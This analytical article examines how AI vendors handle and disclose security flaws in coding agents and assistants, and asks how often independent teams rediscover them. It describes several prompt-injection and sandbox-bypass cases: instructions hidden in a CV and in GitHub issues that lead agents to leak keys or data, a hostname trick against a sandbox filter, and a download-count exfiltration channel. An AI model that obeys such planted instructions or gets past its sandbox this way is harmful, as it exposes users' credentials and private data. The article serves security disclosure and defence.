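For GitHub, the messages would be issues in a repository. A report should qualify if an issue made an agent working on one repository leak data from another, but GitHub would call it expected behaviour if the issue only changed what the agent did within its assigned repository. Guan's attack on Copilot might qualify under the current wording, because he got past GitHub's filter for keys.

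A report of the same data loss could have a different outcome if the user's agent reached GitHub through GitHub's MCP server, a connector that lets an outside AI program use GitHub with the user's credentials. GitHub requires proof that the connector returned data those credentials should not give access to. An agent tricked into copying the user's private code would be using legitimate access, so the report would probably be ineligible however serious the theft was.

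### From policy to practice

Rehberger's report shows how much a written scope leaves to the reviewer's judgment. Anthropic openly reserves sole discretion to decide whether a vulnerability exists, and OpenAI reserves the same discretion over a report's priority and reward, though it promises a detailed explanation when it downgrades a report.

Piao and colleagues studied the policies of 264 vendors, not their handling of reports, so the survey does not show how vendors use this discretion. The researchers could not see the terms of private bounty programmes or the work of internal security teams. Their figures do not show how often a vendor that accepts prompt injection in writing pays for a report of it, or how long the vendor takes to fix the flaw. A vendor with a vague policy may handle reports well, and GitHub's change of mind over Guan's report would be hard to predict from any list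 of exclusions.

Vendors also change their policies often, which makes old decisions difficult to judge. The survey found 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and 2025. Anthropic applies the policy in force when a researcher discloses a vulnerability, so a later version is weak evidence of what the company owed someone who reported a flaw earlier.

Accepting a report does not oblige a vendor to warn its users. Anthropic offers researchers credit in any public disclosure, but only "to the extent we choose to make a public disclosure". Even if a researcher meets every condition in the policy and Anthropic pays a bounty and fixes the flaw, it does not promise to tell anyone else about it.

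## Why do vendors fix or dismiss flaws without a public notice?

Vendors rarely explain in public why they fixed a flaw quietly or dismissed a report. Six reasons appear in their replies to researchers and in arguments others have made for them: the behaviour is a documented design choice, no complete fix exists, the service updates itself, the vendor found the flaw first, the flaw is in a component, or nobody can reproduce the result.

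Any of these reasons might excuse a missing CVE, which mainly serves scanners, but not a missing advisory, which tells people what to do. Guan makes the same distinction in *Even Claude agrees*, an article for The Register (Lyons, 2026), where he says that vendors can reasonably issue CVEs or not, "but the advisory is a must".

### The fault lies in a component

Claude Code can run commands inside a network sandbox, which sends all outgoing traffic through a filter on the user's machine. The user lists the domains that Claude Code may contact, and the filter blocks the rest. Anthropic made the sandbox generally available on 20 October 2025. For the next five weeks, users who set an empty list, expecting to block all network access, got no restriction because the code turned the restriction on only if the list had at least one entry.

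Anthropic fixed the mistake on 24 November in sandbox-runtime, the library that provides the sandbox, and two days later in Claude Code 2.0.55. It then issued CVE-2025-66479 for the library. Guan asked for a CVE for Claude Code too, and Anthropic refused because "the root cause is in the library". Its release note for 2.0.55 mentioned a change to how the proxy looked up domain names but did not call it a security fix.

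Press accounts differ over who found this flaw. Lyons writes that Guan found and reported it, while SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* credits a different researcher. Both are partly right. Anthropic thanks Ben Drucker, by his GitHub username, in its advisory for the library, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) reproduces. Guan says that he found the flaw independently and reported it through HackerOne three days after Drucker raised it on GitHub on 18 November.

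Anthropic had a reasonable argument for refusing the extra CVE. Many products can use the same library, and if each product got its own CVE for a flaw in that library, security teams would have to work out that a dozen CVEs referred to a single mistake. Anthropic also disclosed the flaw, along with a fixed version, to anyone who tracks the library.

But users had configured the sandbox in Claude Code, and Guan told SecurityWeek that most of them do not know the library exists. A scanner that checks only the names of installed applications would not link Claude Code to the library. Guan compares the case with a flaw in React, a widely used web library. The makers of React and of Next.js, a product built on React, each published an advisory. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the library, so it was in a better position than either of them to warn everyone.

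Scoring the library on its own also made the flaw look minor, with a severity of 1.8 out of 10. The CVE record reproduced in Genevois Informatique's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* (2025) assumes an attacker who is already on the machine, has high privileges and can read only a limited amount of data. That may be fair for the library in isolation, but with Claude Code, a stranger can use prompt injection to run commands inside the sandbox without an account on the machine.

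Anthropic made very different assumptions about another Claude Code flaw, which let the agent contact an attacker's domain without asking. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) records a score of 7.1 under the same version of CVSS, for a remote attacker with no privileges and a serious loss of confidential data. The flaws differ, and the empty-list mistake affected only people who had chosen one setting, but much of the gap between the scores comes from where the scorer assumed the attacker would be.

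### The company found the flaw first

A later fault in the same sandbox affected users who had allowed all addresses with a given ending, such as google.com. An attacker could write a hostname with a permitted ending and a special character in the middle. The filter checked the ending and allowed the connection, but the operating system stopped reading at the special character and connected to the attacker's server. The attack required code running inside the sandbox, which a prompt injection could achieve. That code could then send out any credentials or source code it could reach.

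Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had published the corrected code in the library's public repository on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan's report reached HackerOne on 3 April, and Anthropic closed it as a duplicate of an internal finding. Guan accepts this timeline but complains that users had been relying on a boundary that did not hold, and that by 20 May Anthropic had issued no CVE, advisory or changelog note about the flaw.

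Closing the report as a duplicate was ordinary practice, since companies pay bounties for information they don't already have. One argument for staying silent is that companies find and fix many flaws themselves, and publishing an advisory for every one would make the serious ones harder to notice. Another is that if no outsider has noticed a flaw, attackers can learn of it from the announcement and try it on people who have not updated.

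That case holds only if outsiders don't know about the flaw. By Anthropic's own dates, the corrected code was public for four days before Claude Code's users received it, and anyone who studied the change in that time could have learned how to attack the version they were still running. Anthropic's spokesperson told Lyons that "anyone can view" the commit. That is true, but attackers have more reason than most users to read a library's code changes. Guan's report then proved that at least one outsider had found the flaw.

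Users cannot be sure which version is safe, because Guan says the flaw lasted until version 2.1.90 and Anthropic says it fixed the flaw in 2.1.88. An advisory would normally settle the question. ThaiCERT, the Thai government's computer emergency team, published its own notice, *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), on 21 May, the day after Guan's post and seven weeks after the release of 2.1.88.

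Guan overstates the danger in places. He wrote that for users with a wildcard in their list and credentials on the machine, the network boundary "did not exist" for five and a half months. But the filter still stopped ordinary connections to unlisted domains, and only someone who knew the trick could get past it. Neither Lyons nor SecurityWeek reports that anyone used the trick to steal data. Guan also told Lyons that "shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one", which seems too strong as a general rule. Still, people who trust a sandbox may well let an agent do things they would otherwise check by hand, so they are the ones who most need to hear that it failed.

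Anthropic has been more open about such mistakes elsewhere. At the end of May, Willison (2026) praised its new overview of how it isolates its agents, which described some risks the company had missed, including a way to steal data through its own file-upload service. Engineers who design sandboxes can learn from such an overview, but customers need a version number and a date to find out whether last month's version was safe.

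### The behaviour is a documented design choice

The largest dispute about a design choice concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic created it and gave it to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. A program that offers a tool to an agent is called a server, even if it runs on the user's laptop. To set up a local server, someone writes a command in a settings file. The agent's software runs that command to start the server, and the two then exchange text through standard input and output (STDIO). Anthropic's official software kits, which developers use to build MCP products, run whatever command the settings contain.

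Starting in November 2025, four researchers at the security company OX Security looked for products in which an outsider could change those settings, and they found many. Some web applications let visitors type in the command, and LangFlow, an open-source framework owned by IBM, let them do so without logging in. In Windsurf, a code editor, a prompt injection could make the agent rewrite its own settings file, and the new command would run without approval. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the team ran commands on six live platforms.

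OX asked Anthropic to change the protocol, and Anthropic declined. Many articles then reported that Anthropic considers the design a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking what goes into the settings. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* points out that this wording is OX's, and that the only word Anthropic put on the record was "expected". OX first contacted Anthropic in January 2026. Nine days later, Anthropic added a warning to its security policy that developers should use STDIO with caution, a change that OX said "didn't fix anything".

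One argument for the design is that the STDIO connection exists to start programs on the user's machine, so anyone who can edit its settings already has permission to run programs there. If the kits restricted which programs could start, they would break legitimate tools, or attackers would hide the harmful part inside a permitted program. The Model Context Protocol project tells developers in its security policy that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious local server can run any code once someone starts it. According to the security company Cantina, the project's guidance also treats setting up a local server as a code-execution risk that calls for the user's explicit consent.

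One of OX's own results supports part of this argument. Flowise, a tool for building agents, permitted only a short list of commands to guard against this danger. OX got past the list in one step by putting its own command in the arguments of a permitted one. Such a list in the official kits, one of the changes OX wanted, could fail in the same way.

OX's other suggestions are stronger. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* proposes that developers define the complete commands in advance and let users choose among them. Failing that, a developer who wants to accept arbitrary commands would have to switch on a setting labelled as dangerous. The label would not stop an attack, but developers would see it as they wrote the risky line, whereas a warning in a policy file is easy to miss. "Developers are not security engineers," the researchers said in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic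 MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, and the number of products with the same mistake suggests they have a point.

The numbers in OX's headline are less trustworthy than its demonstrations. The 150 million figure counts downloads of the MCP software kits, and Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* notes that automated build systems inflate such counts by fetching the same package repeatedly. OX does not publish how it calculated its figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers. VentureBeat reports that the researchers extrapolated from 7,000 servers they found on public addresses with STDIO active. It does not give the calculation either, and later in the same article it describes the 200,000 as servers that OX "documented". Even the 7,000 are vulnerable only where an outsider can influence the command. The easiest figure to check is much smaller.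 OX found a little over 915 public LangFlow installations using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. OX also sells a product that detects this kind of configuration, so it benefits from the larger numbers.

Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, recommends reading OX's work but considers the technical finding narrower than its headline. That seems right, because the protocol does what its designers intended, and the clearest mistakes were in products that let strangers reach a setting meant for the machine's owner. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* accordingly lists CVE numbers for products such as LiteLLM, Flowise and Windsurf but none for the protocol.

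A vendor that relies on a documented design still has to make sure people know about it. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, credited Anthropic with updating its guidance but told VentureBeat that "guidance is not an architectural control". The guidance mainly helps developers who read it before they build a product. Those who had already shipped one needed to be told to check it, and OX gave much of that notice through more than 30 separate disclosures. Anthropic's warning about its code-review agent has the same weakness.

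### No complete fix exists

Vendors may never fully fix prompt injection. An advisory describing an attack that still works helps attackers and gives customers no patch to install. The problem is worse for agents because many of the attacks are simple. A warning that a pull request's title can make an agent publish its keys, for example, reveals most of the method. GitHub came close to this reasoning when it described Guan's Copilot finding as an architectural limitation.

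The MCP disclosures show that a flaw can be published without a fix. In its summary of ten CVEs, OX listed three products as patched and six only as "reported". The tenth CVE was for a flaw in a framework called Upsonic, whose developers had not fully fixed it and responded by warning users about running arbitrary commands through MCP settings. OX told users of unpatched products to keep them away from outside input or switch them off, which is inconvenient but can be done the same day.

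OX reported a flaw in LangFlow on 11 January 2026 and spent two months trying to get an answer. LangFlow's maintainers acknowledged it directly on 18 March. OX published on 15 April, 94 days after its report, when the product still had no complete fix.

When a flaw has no fix, a vendor can reasonably withhold technical detail, and can delay a notice while it is actually working on the problem. But the lack of a fix is a poor reason for permanent silence, because users can usually revoke an agent's key or turn a feature off. The argument no longer applies once somebody else publishes the attack, because attackers then have the details and the vendor's silence only keeps customers from hearing about it from the company they rely on.

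### The service updates itself

Notion is an online workspace with an AI assistant that can edit a user's documents. PromptArmor, a company that monitors the security of AI products for its customers, hid instructions in a job applicant's CV. When a user asked the assistant to update a hiring tracker from the CV, the assistant inserted an image whose web address contained the tracker's text. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent salary expectations and candidate feedback to the attacker's server. Notion asked the user whether to trust the address, but it had already saved the edit, so the browser sent the data before the user could answer.

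PromptArmor reported this Notion flaw through HackerOne on 24 December 2025, and rewrote the report the same day when asked for a different format. On 29 December it received a reply closing the report as "Not Applicable". PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026. Notion contacted PromptArmor that day and had a fix running by that night.

According to an update in PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, HackerOne's staff apparently closed the report before Notion's team saw it, so Notion had not made the decision that PromptArmor first attributed to it. PromptArmor's timeline lists no attempt to reach Notion by another route in the nine days between the rejection and publication, which included New Year. An email might have produced the same fix without exposing anyone. But PromptArmor had used the official channel and had its report rejected, and Project Zero also publishes in that situation.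 Superhuman, which makes an email assistant, handled a similar report better, and Willison credits it with treating the report as a high priority and issuing a fix.

The best argument for not announcing fixes to hosted products is that customers have nothing to install, as with Notion's fix. Everyone gets the new version at the same time, scanners have no installed copy to check, and people who receive alerts that require no action may start ignoring the ones that do.

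The fix could not recover any data that had already leaked. A company that had run strangers' CVs through the assistant before 7 January might want to know whether data from its hiring tracker had leaked. Notion could probably search its records for suspicious images far more easily than a customer. If the records were complete and the search found nothing, Notion would have a good reason not to alarm anyone, but otherwise it would need to tell any customers it found were affected. It is unconfirmed whether Notion ran such a search or told its customers about the flaw.

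A notice would also have made clear how much Notion had fixed. Notion confirmed a fix for document edits, but PromptArmor had described a second, more limited leak through the assistant that drafts messages in Notion Mail.

### Nobody can reproduce the result

Vendors may dismiss a report because they cannot reproduce the flaw. The report may be wrong, since some researchers mistake a model's odd answer for a breach, and an advisory about a flaw that doesn't exist would waste security teams' time. This is the most defensible of the six reasons, provided the vendor has seriously tried to reproduce the flaw.

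How serious an attempt to reproduce a flaw needs to be depends on where the fault is. The empty-list mistake in Claude Code's sandbox did not depend on how the model happened to respond. Guan tried the same forbidden connection on two consecutive versions, and it succeeded on 2.0.54 and failed on 2.0.55. Anyone with both versions could repeat that test. Guan's evidence from Copilot's code did not depend on the model either.

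Reports that mix the two kinds of fault are easier to misjudge. Notion uses a model to scan uploaded documents and warn users about malicious ones. PromptArmor made no particular effort to evade the scanner, because it wanted to demonstrate the leak and an attacker could put the instructions somewhere Notion did not seem to scan. A reviewer who uploaded the CV and saw a warning might have concluded that the attack failed. There is no evidence that this happened at HackerOne, but a reviewer could have avoided this mistake by testing only whether Notion saved an edit before the user approved it.

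A model's opinion can't replace such a test, because models often agree with a confident description of a flaw. Guan published a screenshot in which Claude called his hostname trick "a real bypass of the network sandbox filter", and Lyons based her headline on it. Anthropic's fix is much better evidence that the flaw was real.

### Which omissions the reasons excuse

| Reason | Does it justify having no CVE? | Does it justify having no notice? |
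|---|---|---|
| Documented design choice | Yes, for the design itself; products that misuse it need their own | No, if people are misusing it |
| No complete fix | No | Only for a limited time |
| The service updates itself | Usually | Only if good records show that nobody used the flaw |
| The company found it first | No | No |
| The fault lies in a component | Yes, if the component has a CVE | No |
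| Nobody can reproduce it | Yes, until somebody does | Yes, until somebody does or the vendor changes the product because of the report |

Whether vendors should disclose flaws they find themselves is the question most open to dispute, because no vendor could write a full advisory for every bug its staff fix. But the sensible way to limit the number of advisories is by how much harm a flaw could have done, which doesn't depend on who found it. A flaw that defeats a protection the user deliberately switched on should almost always get an advisory, because the user has been making decisions on the assumption that the protection worked.

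A notice can also be very short. Anthropic could have added one sentence to the release note it was already writing for Claude Code 2.0.55, telling users that an empty list had left the network open since October and that they should consider replacing any credentials on machines where they had used that setting.

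## Have independent teams found the same flaw in different vendors' agents?

Independent teams have found the same flaw at least once. In April 2026, Pillar Security and Microsoft reported the same weakness in agents from Google and Anthropic, thirteen days apart. The two teams seem to have worked independently of each other, although Guan had published a very similar attack on GitHub's Copilot the day before Pillar's report. Most of the other findings that the press has called "the same flaw" have much less in common.

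### Three degrees of sameness

When two reports describe the same fault in the same product, one patch resolves both. For example, Drucker and Guan reported the empty-list mistake in Claude Code's sandbox within three days of each other.

Reports may instead describe the same mechanism in different products, as with Guan's Comment and Control. The code differs, so each vendor has to write its own patch, but anyone who understands the attack on one product knows what to try on the others.

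Flaws in different vendors' agents are least alike when the products share only general conditions, such as reading strangers' text while holding private data. Nearly every useful agent does this, so the details of an attack on one are little help in attacking another. Publishing early therefore endangers other vendors' customers mainly when their agents' flaws work by the same mechanism.

When one researcher finds that the same attack works on three vendors' products, the vendors have probably made similar design choices. The products share a flaw pattern, but this doesn't show how likely a second team is to find the flaw. Evidence of parallel discovery requires two teams, the date each found the flaw, and some reason to think that neither learned from the other.

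### Thirteen days in April

Pillar sells a tool that scans automated workflows for AI agents. The tool flagged a job in Google's public Draco repository, where a Gemini agent read each new issue and chose a label for it. Anyone could start the job by opening an issue, and the agent ran in a mode that approved every action automatically. Lisichkin (2026) recounts what followed, with dates, in *My Agentic Trust Issues*.

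Google's developers had kept the GitHub token out of the agent's environment (the set of values a program receives when it starts) and left a comment explaining that this step handled untrusted input. But the process that started the agent still held other keys in its own environment, and the agent could read them. Pillar's researchers put instructions in an issue, and the agent posted the keys publicly. The researchers blanked the issue immediately and reported the leak to Google on 16 April.

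Google acknowledged the report the same day. On 17 April, Pillar told Google that more of its repositories ran the same workflow and that the pattern came from Google's own templates and best-practice page. Google disabled the workflow in several places. Pillar eventually counted at least eight vulnerable repositories besides the one for Gemini CLI.

On 20 April, Pillar submitted a demonstration in which an outsider went from opening an issue to changing Gemini CLI's code. The attack relied on a second leak, in which GitHub's standard step for downloading a project left the token the attacker needed on disk. Pillar ran it on copies of Google's workflows and relaxed the agent's system prompt, so the demonstration shows how much damage a fooled agent could do but not how easily an attacker could fool it. Google published its advisory on 24 April, and Lisichkin's account came out on 5 May.

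Microsoft's threat intelligence team started from injection attempts it had seen in public repositories, including one by an attacker who seemed to be testing methods on a copy of a large documentation project. The team then set up a test project with Claude Code Action and had a frontier AI model probe it from the outside. After an hour without useful results, the researchers gave the model the action's source code, directed the search themselves, and found the file-reading tool that Anthropic had left outside its sandbox.

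They reported the flaw through HackerOne on 29 April. Anthropic released a fix on 5 May, and Microsoft (2026) published its findings on 5 June.

In both cases, the vendor had removed keys from the place where the agent's commands ran but left them in a process the agent could still inspect. Google's patch began enforcing its list of permitted commands, while Anthropic's blocked access to certain system files, so neither would have fixed the other product. But someone who had read one report would have known where to look in the other product.

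There is good evidence that Microsoft did not get the idea from Pillar. Microsoft reported its finding six days before Lisichkin's account appeared. Google had already published its advisory by then, but without mentioning that an agent could read another process's keys.

It is harder to rule out Guan as a common source. In a post on 15 April, he described how GitHub's filter protected one Copilot process but left the keys in neighbouring ones. Pillar would have had to move very fast to read the post, find a Google workflow, test it and report it by the next day, and Lisichkin attributes the discovery to routine scanning. Microsoft had two weeks between the post and its own report. It also owns GitHub, whose staff had known of Guan's finding since February, although there is no sign that they told Microsoft's threat intelligence team. If Microsoft did borrow the idea from his post, the two-week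 gap shows how quickly a public attack on one product can lead to a working attack on another.

### Novee's findings at three vendors

Meged's research at Novee covered agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged used only the vendors' own repositories and default settings so that none of them could blame a customer's configuration. Meged released his findings in late July and presented the full technical details in August at Black Hat USA, a large annual security conference.

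Anthropic fixed its agent three times over about three months, according to Ben Arent's talk notes, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*. The agent's harness ran 23 checks on each shell command. Meged found a command that passed the checks but made the program receiving it start another program. Anthropic responded by removing most of the agent's shell access.

Meged then found that Claude Code had an internal list of more than 40 read-only commands it approved without asking the user. A second list was supposed to confine those commands to the project's folder, but it left some out, and these could read any file on the machine. Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model and that the restriction had never been a security barrier, but that it would be interested in evidence of data theft. Meged then demonstrated a theft, using a feature that published the agent's results in the job's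 summary. Anthropic closed that route but did not stop the agent from reading the files.

Meged next needed another way to get the data out. Claude Code's web tool could contact about 98 sites without asking permission, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and see how often people download it. The agent's requests changed those public download counts in a pattern that let Meged reconstruct a secret.

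This last flaw became CVE-2026-54316. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates the advisory to 17 June, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists every version from 0.2.54 up to, but not including, 2.1.163 as affected. Scorers differ on its severity. Intruder, a vulnerability tracker, shows a medium score of 6.0 under CVSS version 4.0 and a critical 9.1 under version 3.1. The higher score is based on the assumptions that the attack needs no action by a user and that it can alter data as well as expose it. The assumption about altering data is odd, because the advisory describes only data theft. A security team that sorts its work by severity would treat the flaw very differently depending on which score its tools showed.

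The Google finding is the hardest to classify. In April, SecurityWeek's *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks* reported Novee's finding that Gemini CLI trusted the settings in any folder it opened. Lisichkin likewise credits Meged with the folder problem and himself with the ignored list of permitted commands. But the attack in Arent's notes on the August talk depends on the ignored list and on reading a neighbouring process's keys, as Pillar's did.

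The joint credit in Google's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces, does not show who found which fault. If Meged reported the ignored list before Pillar published, two teams found the same fault in the same product within a short time. But he may have added the fault to his talk after reading Pillar's account, and the date of his report to Google is unconfirmed.

Google changed Gemini CLI to ignore settings in a folder until the operator explicitly trusts it, which broke some existing workflows. Google also warned that other workflows "may fail silently" under the newly enforced command list (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Accepting this disruption suggests that Google took the problem seriously. The UAE Cyber Security Council included the later CVE, CVE-2026-12537, in a notice to companies.

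Meged attacked an OpenAI workflow in which two runs of the Codex agent shared a folder. The first run read strangers' issues and had no access to the project's token, but it could write to AGENTS.md, a file that Codex loads as instructions. The second run had the token and followed the instructions in that file. OpenAI changed its own repository to split the work into separate jobs with separate copies of the project. Witts writes that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities, but Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports Novee's warning that customers who built similar workflows may still be exposed.

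Meged attributes all of these flaws to one architectural assumption. Part of the harness labels something safe, and a later part relies on that label in a situation where it is no longer true. This pattern is useful to look for, but it also fits many flaws in ordinary software. His Google attack uses the same mechanism as Pillar's and Microsoft's, but his OpenAI attack uses a different one. Knowing about Anthropic's approved websites would not have helped anyone find the OpenAI attack.

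### One product, several teams

There is better support for the weaker claim that different teams keep finding ways around the same defences. Black Hat (2026) published slides from its Asian conference that list one team's command-injection reports on coding agents. In these cases, a harness checks a command but misses something that the shell will run, much as Anthropic's 23 checks did in Meged's first attack. The team had made 21 reports across eleven products, including four on Claude Code, four on Amazon's Kiro and two on Gemini CLI. At most five had received CVEs.

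Another team, GMO Flatt Security, found a different flaw in Claude Code Action from the one Microsoft found. In one mode, the action did not check whether a person or an automated account had triggered it, which let outsiders start jobs they should not have been able to start. trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* compares the two flaws and warns that they have separate fixes. A maintainer who remembered only that "the Claude Code Action flaw" had a patch could easily install one fix and miss the other.

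The same article says GMO Flatt's researcher, RyotaK, reported about fifty ways around the agent's permission controls. It also relays his account of a February 2026 attack on Cline, another coding agent. Attackers compromised a workflow that used Claude Code Action, stole a publishing token and released a malicious version of Cline, which stayed available for about eight hours. This account is third-hand, but if it is accurate, criminals were exploiting this type of weakness two months before Pillar and Microsoft reported their findings.

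Microsoft and Meged also used the same system file in Anthropic's product to get at the keys. Meged read it with shell commands, while Microsoft used the file-reading tool. They may have been working at the same time, since Meged's last finding got its advisory in June after roughly three months of fixes. Anthropic fixed Microsoft's version within six days. Its reply to Meged was less receptive, but it concerned the ability to read files in general, before he had shown that he could steal anything with it. The responses may differ because of what each report demonstrated.

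### Paying for each bypass

Anthropic paid Meged a bounty in every round, and he thinks the bounties hid the larger problem. A bounty puts a price on one bug, he told Help Net Security, so a vendor can pay generously each time "and still treat each one as isolated". Closing the report then suggests that the danger is over when the fix has closed only one route of attack. He does not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and he says its fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy. He wants harnesses to check again when they act on an earlier decision.

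His own experience supports his view, because he learned from each patch what Anthropic now blocked and where to look next. RyotaK's fifty bypasses and the four reports in the Black Hat slides also suggest that Anthropic was unlikely to eliminate the flaws by fixing them one at a time.

But the payments probably did not cause this. Google also rewards individual reports, and it thanked Meged and Lisichkin for using its reward programme, yet it changed Gemini CLI's trust model within days of seeing Pillar's full demonstration. Meged praises Google for calling the change an "Update to the Trust Model", which suggests that a vendor can pay for single bugs and still recognise a design fault. Google may have been more alarmed because Pillar had shown how a stranger could rewrite a product that many people install. Anthropic's first fix also went beyond a small repair, removing most of the shell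 access.

Lisichkin warns that even Google's structural change, which now enforces a list of permitted commands, leaves keys exposed if the list includes any command that can read files. Customers are responsible for writing the list.

Meged's argument is stronger when applied to public notices. CVE-2026-54316 describes a single website that Claude Code trusted too much. Someone who read only that record would update the software without learning that this was the third time in about three months that a researcher had stolen secrets from the same product. One advisory covering all three would have given customers a better reason to ask whether the agent needed those secrets.

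### The July 2026 clusters

In July, The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) covered four pieces of research and said "the flaw is the same one". Manifold Security showed that a browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read private email. An academic team used an email to plant false memories in an agent, succeeding in more than half of the attempts. Researchers at Semgrep trained a downloadable model to write insecure code with ten examples, for less than £75. PromptArmor tracked 2,517 of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found that 931 had changed within six weeks.

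These four problems share general conditions at most, and fixing any one of them would not help with the other three. Semgrep's researchers had corrupted the model itself, which does not fit The Next Web's argument that in each case the model works properly and the failure lies in what surrounds it. PromptArmor measured how often the connectors changed and did not demonstrate an attack. The Manifold case is worrying even without a shared flaw, because the company says it told Anthropic in May and that the attack still worked eight releases later.

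The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, compiled five findings for the same month, none of which is among The Next Web's four: Intezer and Kodem on Kiro, Manifold on Microsoft's Azure DevOps, Accomplish AI on Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and Zenity on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent Builder. Intezer and Kodem are the pair most worth investigating because they studied the same product, but it is unconfirmed whether they found the same fault or when either reported it. In an earlier possible case, Invariant Labs reported on GitHub's agent connector and Legit Security on GitLab's Duo assistant in May 2025, but it is also unconfirmed when each team made its discovery.

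The two lists of July findings have nothing in common, which suggests a busy month more than a single flaw turning up everywhere. July was busy partly because Black Hat USA takes place in early August and companies start publicising their talks beforehand. On 31 July, *Novee to reveal AI agent & Java flaws at Black Hat* (Mitchell, 2026) announced four sessions by Novee. At the same conference, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), Check Point researchers presented a year's work on eleven vulnerabilities in the software kits that developers use to build agents. Like Meged, they concluded that the real fault lay in the software around the model. The two teams announced this at the same time because of the conference schedule, so the timing doesn't show when either of them reached that conclusion.

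Headlines make such findings look more alike than they are. Check Point's targets included Google's Agent Development Kit. Pillar Security also reported a flaw involving that kit, but it was in the automated jobs on the kit's public repository, where an agent open to strangers could manipulate another that had more authority. Installing a newer version of the kit would not fix those jobs. The Information ran a story about four vendors under the headline *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot*, but the story's opening sentence refers to "flaws".

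The same caution applies to trust between agents, the subject of a report by Syed Anas Mohiuddin in October 2026. Pillar had already described its case in Google's repository. Before that, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, had shown how a malicious agent could exploit another agent's trust in its partners, and had stressed that this was not a vulnerability in the protocol connecting them. So it was well known by October that trust between agents could be exploited. It is unconfirmed whether Mohiuddin's finding shares a mechanism with either of the earlier ones.

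### Convergence or a crowd

The table sets out the cases that have enough detail to compare, along with The Next Web's cluster.

| Finders | Vendor and product | Dates | Evidence of independence | What the findings share | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drucker; Guan | Anthropic, Claude Code sandbox | Raised 18 and 21 November 2025 | Guan says he found it independently; Drucker had already raised it on GitHub | Same fault | Fixed; CVE for the library only |
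| Lisichkin; Meged | Google, Gemini CLI | Lisichkin reported 16 April 2026; Meged's date unconfirmed; advisory 24 April | Google credits both but does not say who found what | Possibly the same fault | Joint advisory, rated 10.0 |
| Lisichkin; Microsoft | Google, Gemini CLI; Anthropic, Claude Code Action | Reported 16 and 29 April 2026; published 5 May and 5 June | Different starting points; Microsoft reported before Lisichkin published; both came after Guan's post | Same mechanism | Both vendors issued fixes |
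| Microsoft; GMO Flatt Security | Anthropic, Claude Code Action | Microsoft reported 29 April 2026; GMO Flatt's date unconfirmed | Different faults | General conditions, in one product | Separate fixes |
| Meged | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI coding agents | Published July and August 2026 | None, since one researcher found them all | Mostly general conditions | Changes by all three; a CVE for Anthropic's last flaw |
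| Manifold; an academic team; Semgrep; PromptArmor | Several | July 2026 | Separate projects | General conditions at most | Manifold says Anthropic's flaw persisted; others unconfirmed |

The vendors' designs are similar partly because their agents run on the same platform, GitHub Actions. It supplies keys to jobs in a standard way, and its download step saves a token to disk unless the maintainer turns that off. Google's templates then spread one risky setup to many projects. Some of the vendors' shared flaws therefore come from inherited defaults rather than separate mistakes.

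Many researchers are also working in the same small area. Lisichkin mentions in passing that Google's agent had refused five researchers who asked it for secrets by name. He does not identify them, but if he means outsiders, then several people besides Pillar's team had tested the same agent. Many of the teams in this area work for companies that sell protection for agents, which gives them a reason to study the best-known products and to describe what they find as an industry-wide problem.

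The danger is just as great if researchers find the same flaws only because many people examine the same few products. With enough people looking, two of them will eventually find the same fault, and a vendor that is keeping a report secret cannot tell who will find it next. Vendors could settle some of the doubtful cases, because they know when each report arrived and which ones they closed as duplicates. Google, for example, could say whether Meged told it about the ignored command list before or after Pillar did.

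## How long can a flaw be kept secret if others can find it?

An embargo protects users only while attackers do not know about the flaw. It lets the vendor work on a fix without describing the flaw to attackers, but users keep running the product without knowing they should switch it off or change their keys. If an attacker finds the flaw on day 10 of a 90-day embargo, users spend the other 80 days with neither a fix nor a warning. The right length for an embargo therefore depends on how quickly other people are likely to find the same flaw. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI agents, and nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary software such as browsers and operating systems.

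### A simple formula

Suppose that other people find a given flaw at a constant average rate, r, and that no discovery affects the chance of another. The chance that at least one of them finds it within a time T is

1 − exp(−rT)

The second term is the chance that nobody finds the flaw during T. If we divide T into many short intervals, the chance of no discovery in each one is slightly below 1, and multiplying these chances together gives exp(−rT).

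A flaw with a 15% chance of rediscovery in a year has a rediscovery rate r of about 0.163 per year. For a 90-day embargo (T is about a quarter of a year), rT is about 0.04, so the chance of rediscovery before the embargo ends is about 4%. Most researchers would probably accept that risk in exchange for a fix.

Suppose five vendors' agents share a flaw pattern, and people find it in each product at that rate. The rates add, so rT becomes 0.2 and the chance that someone finds the flaw in at least one of the five is about 18%. If the mechanism is the same in all five, that person also knows what to try on the other four.

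These inputs are illustrative. 15% is the low end of a 2017 estimate for ordinary software, and five is a convenient number of products.

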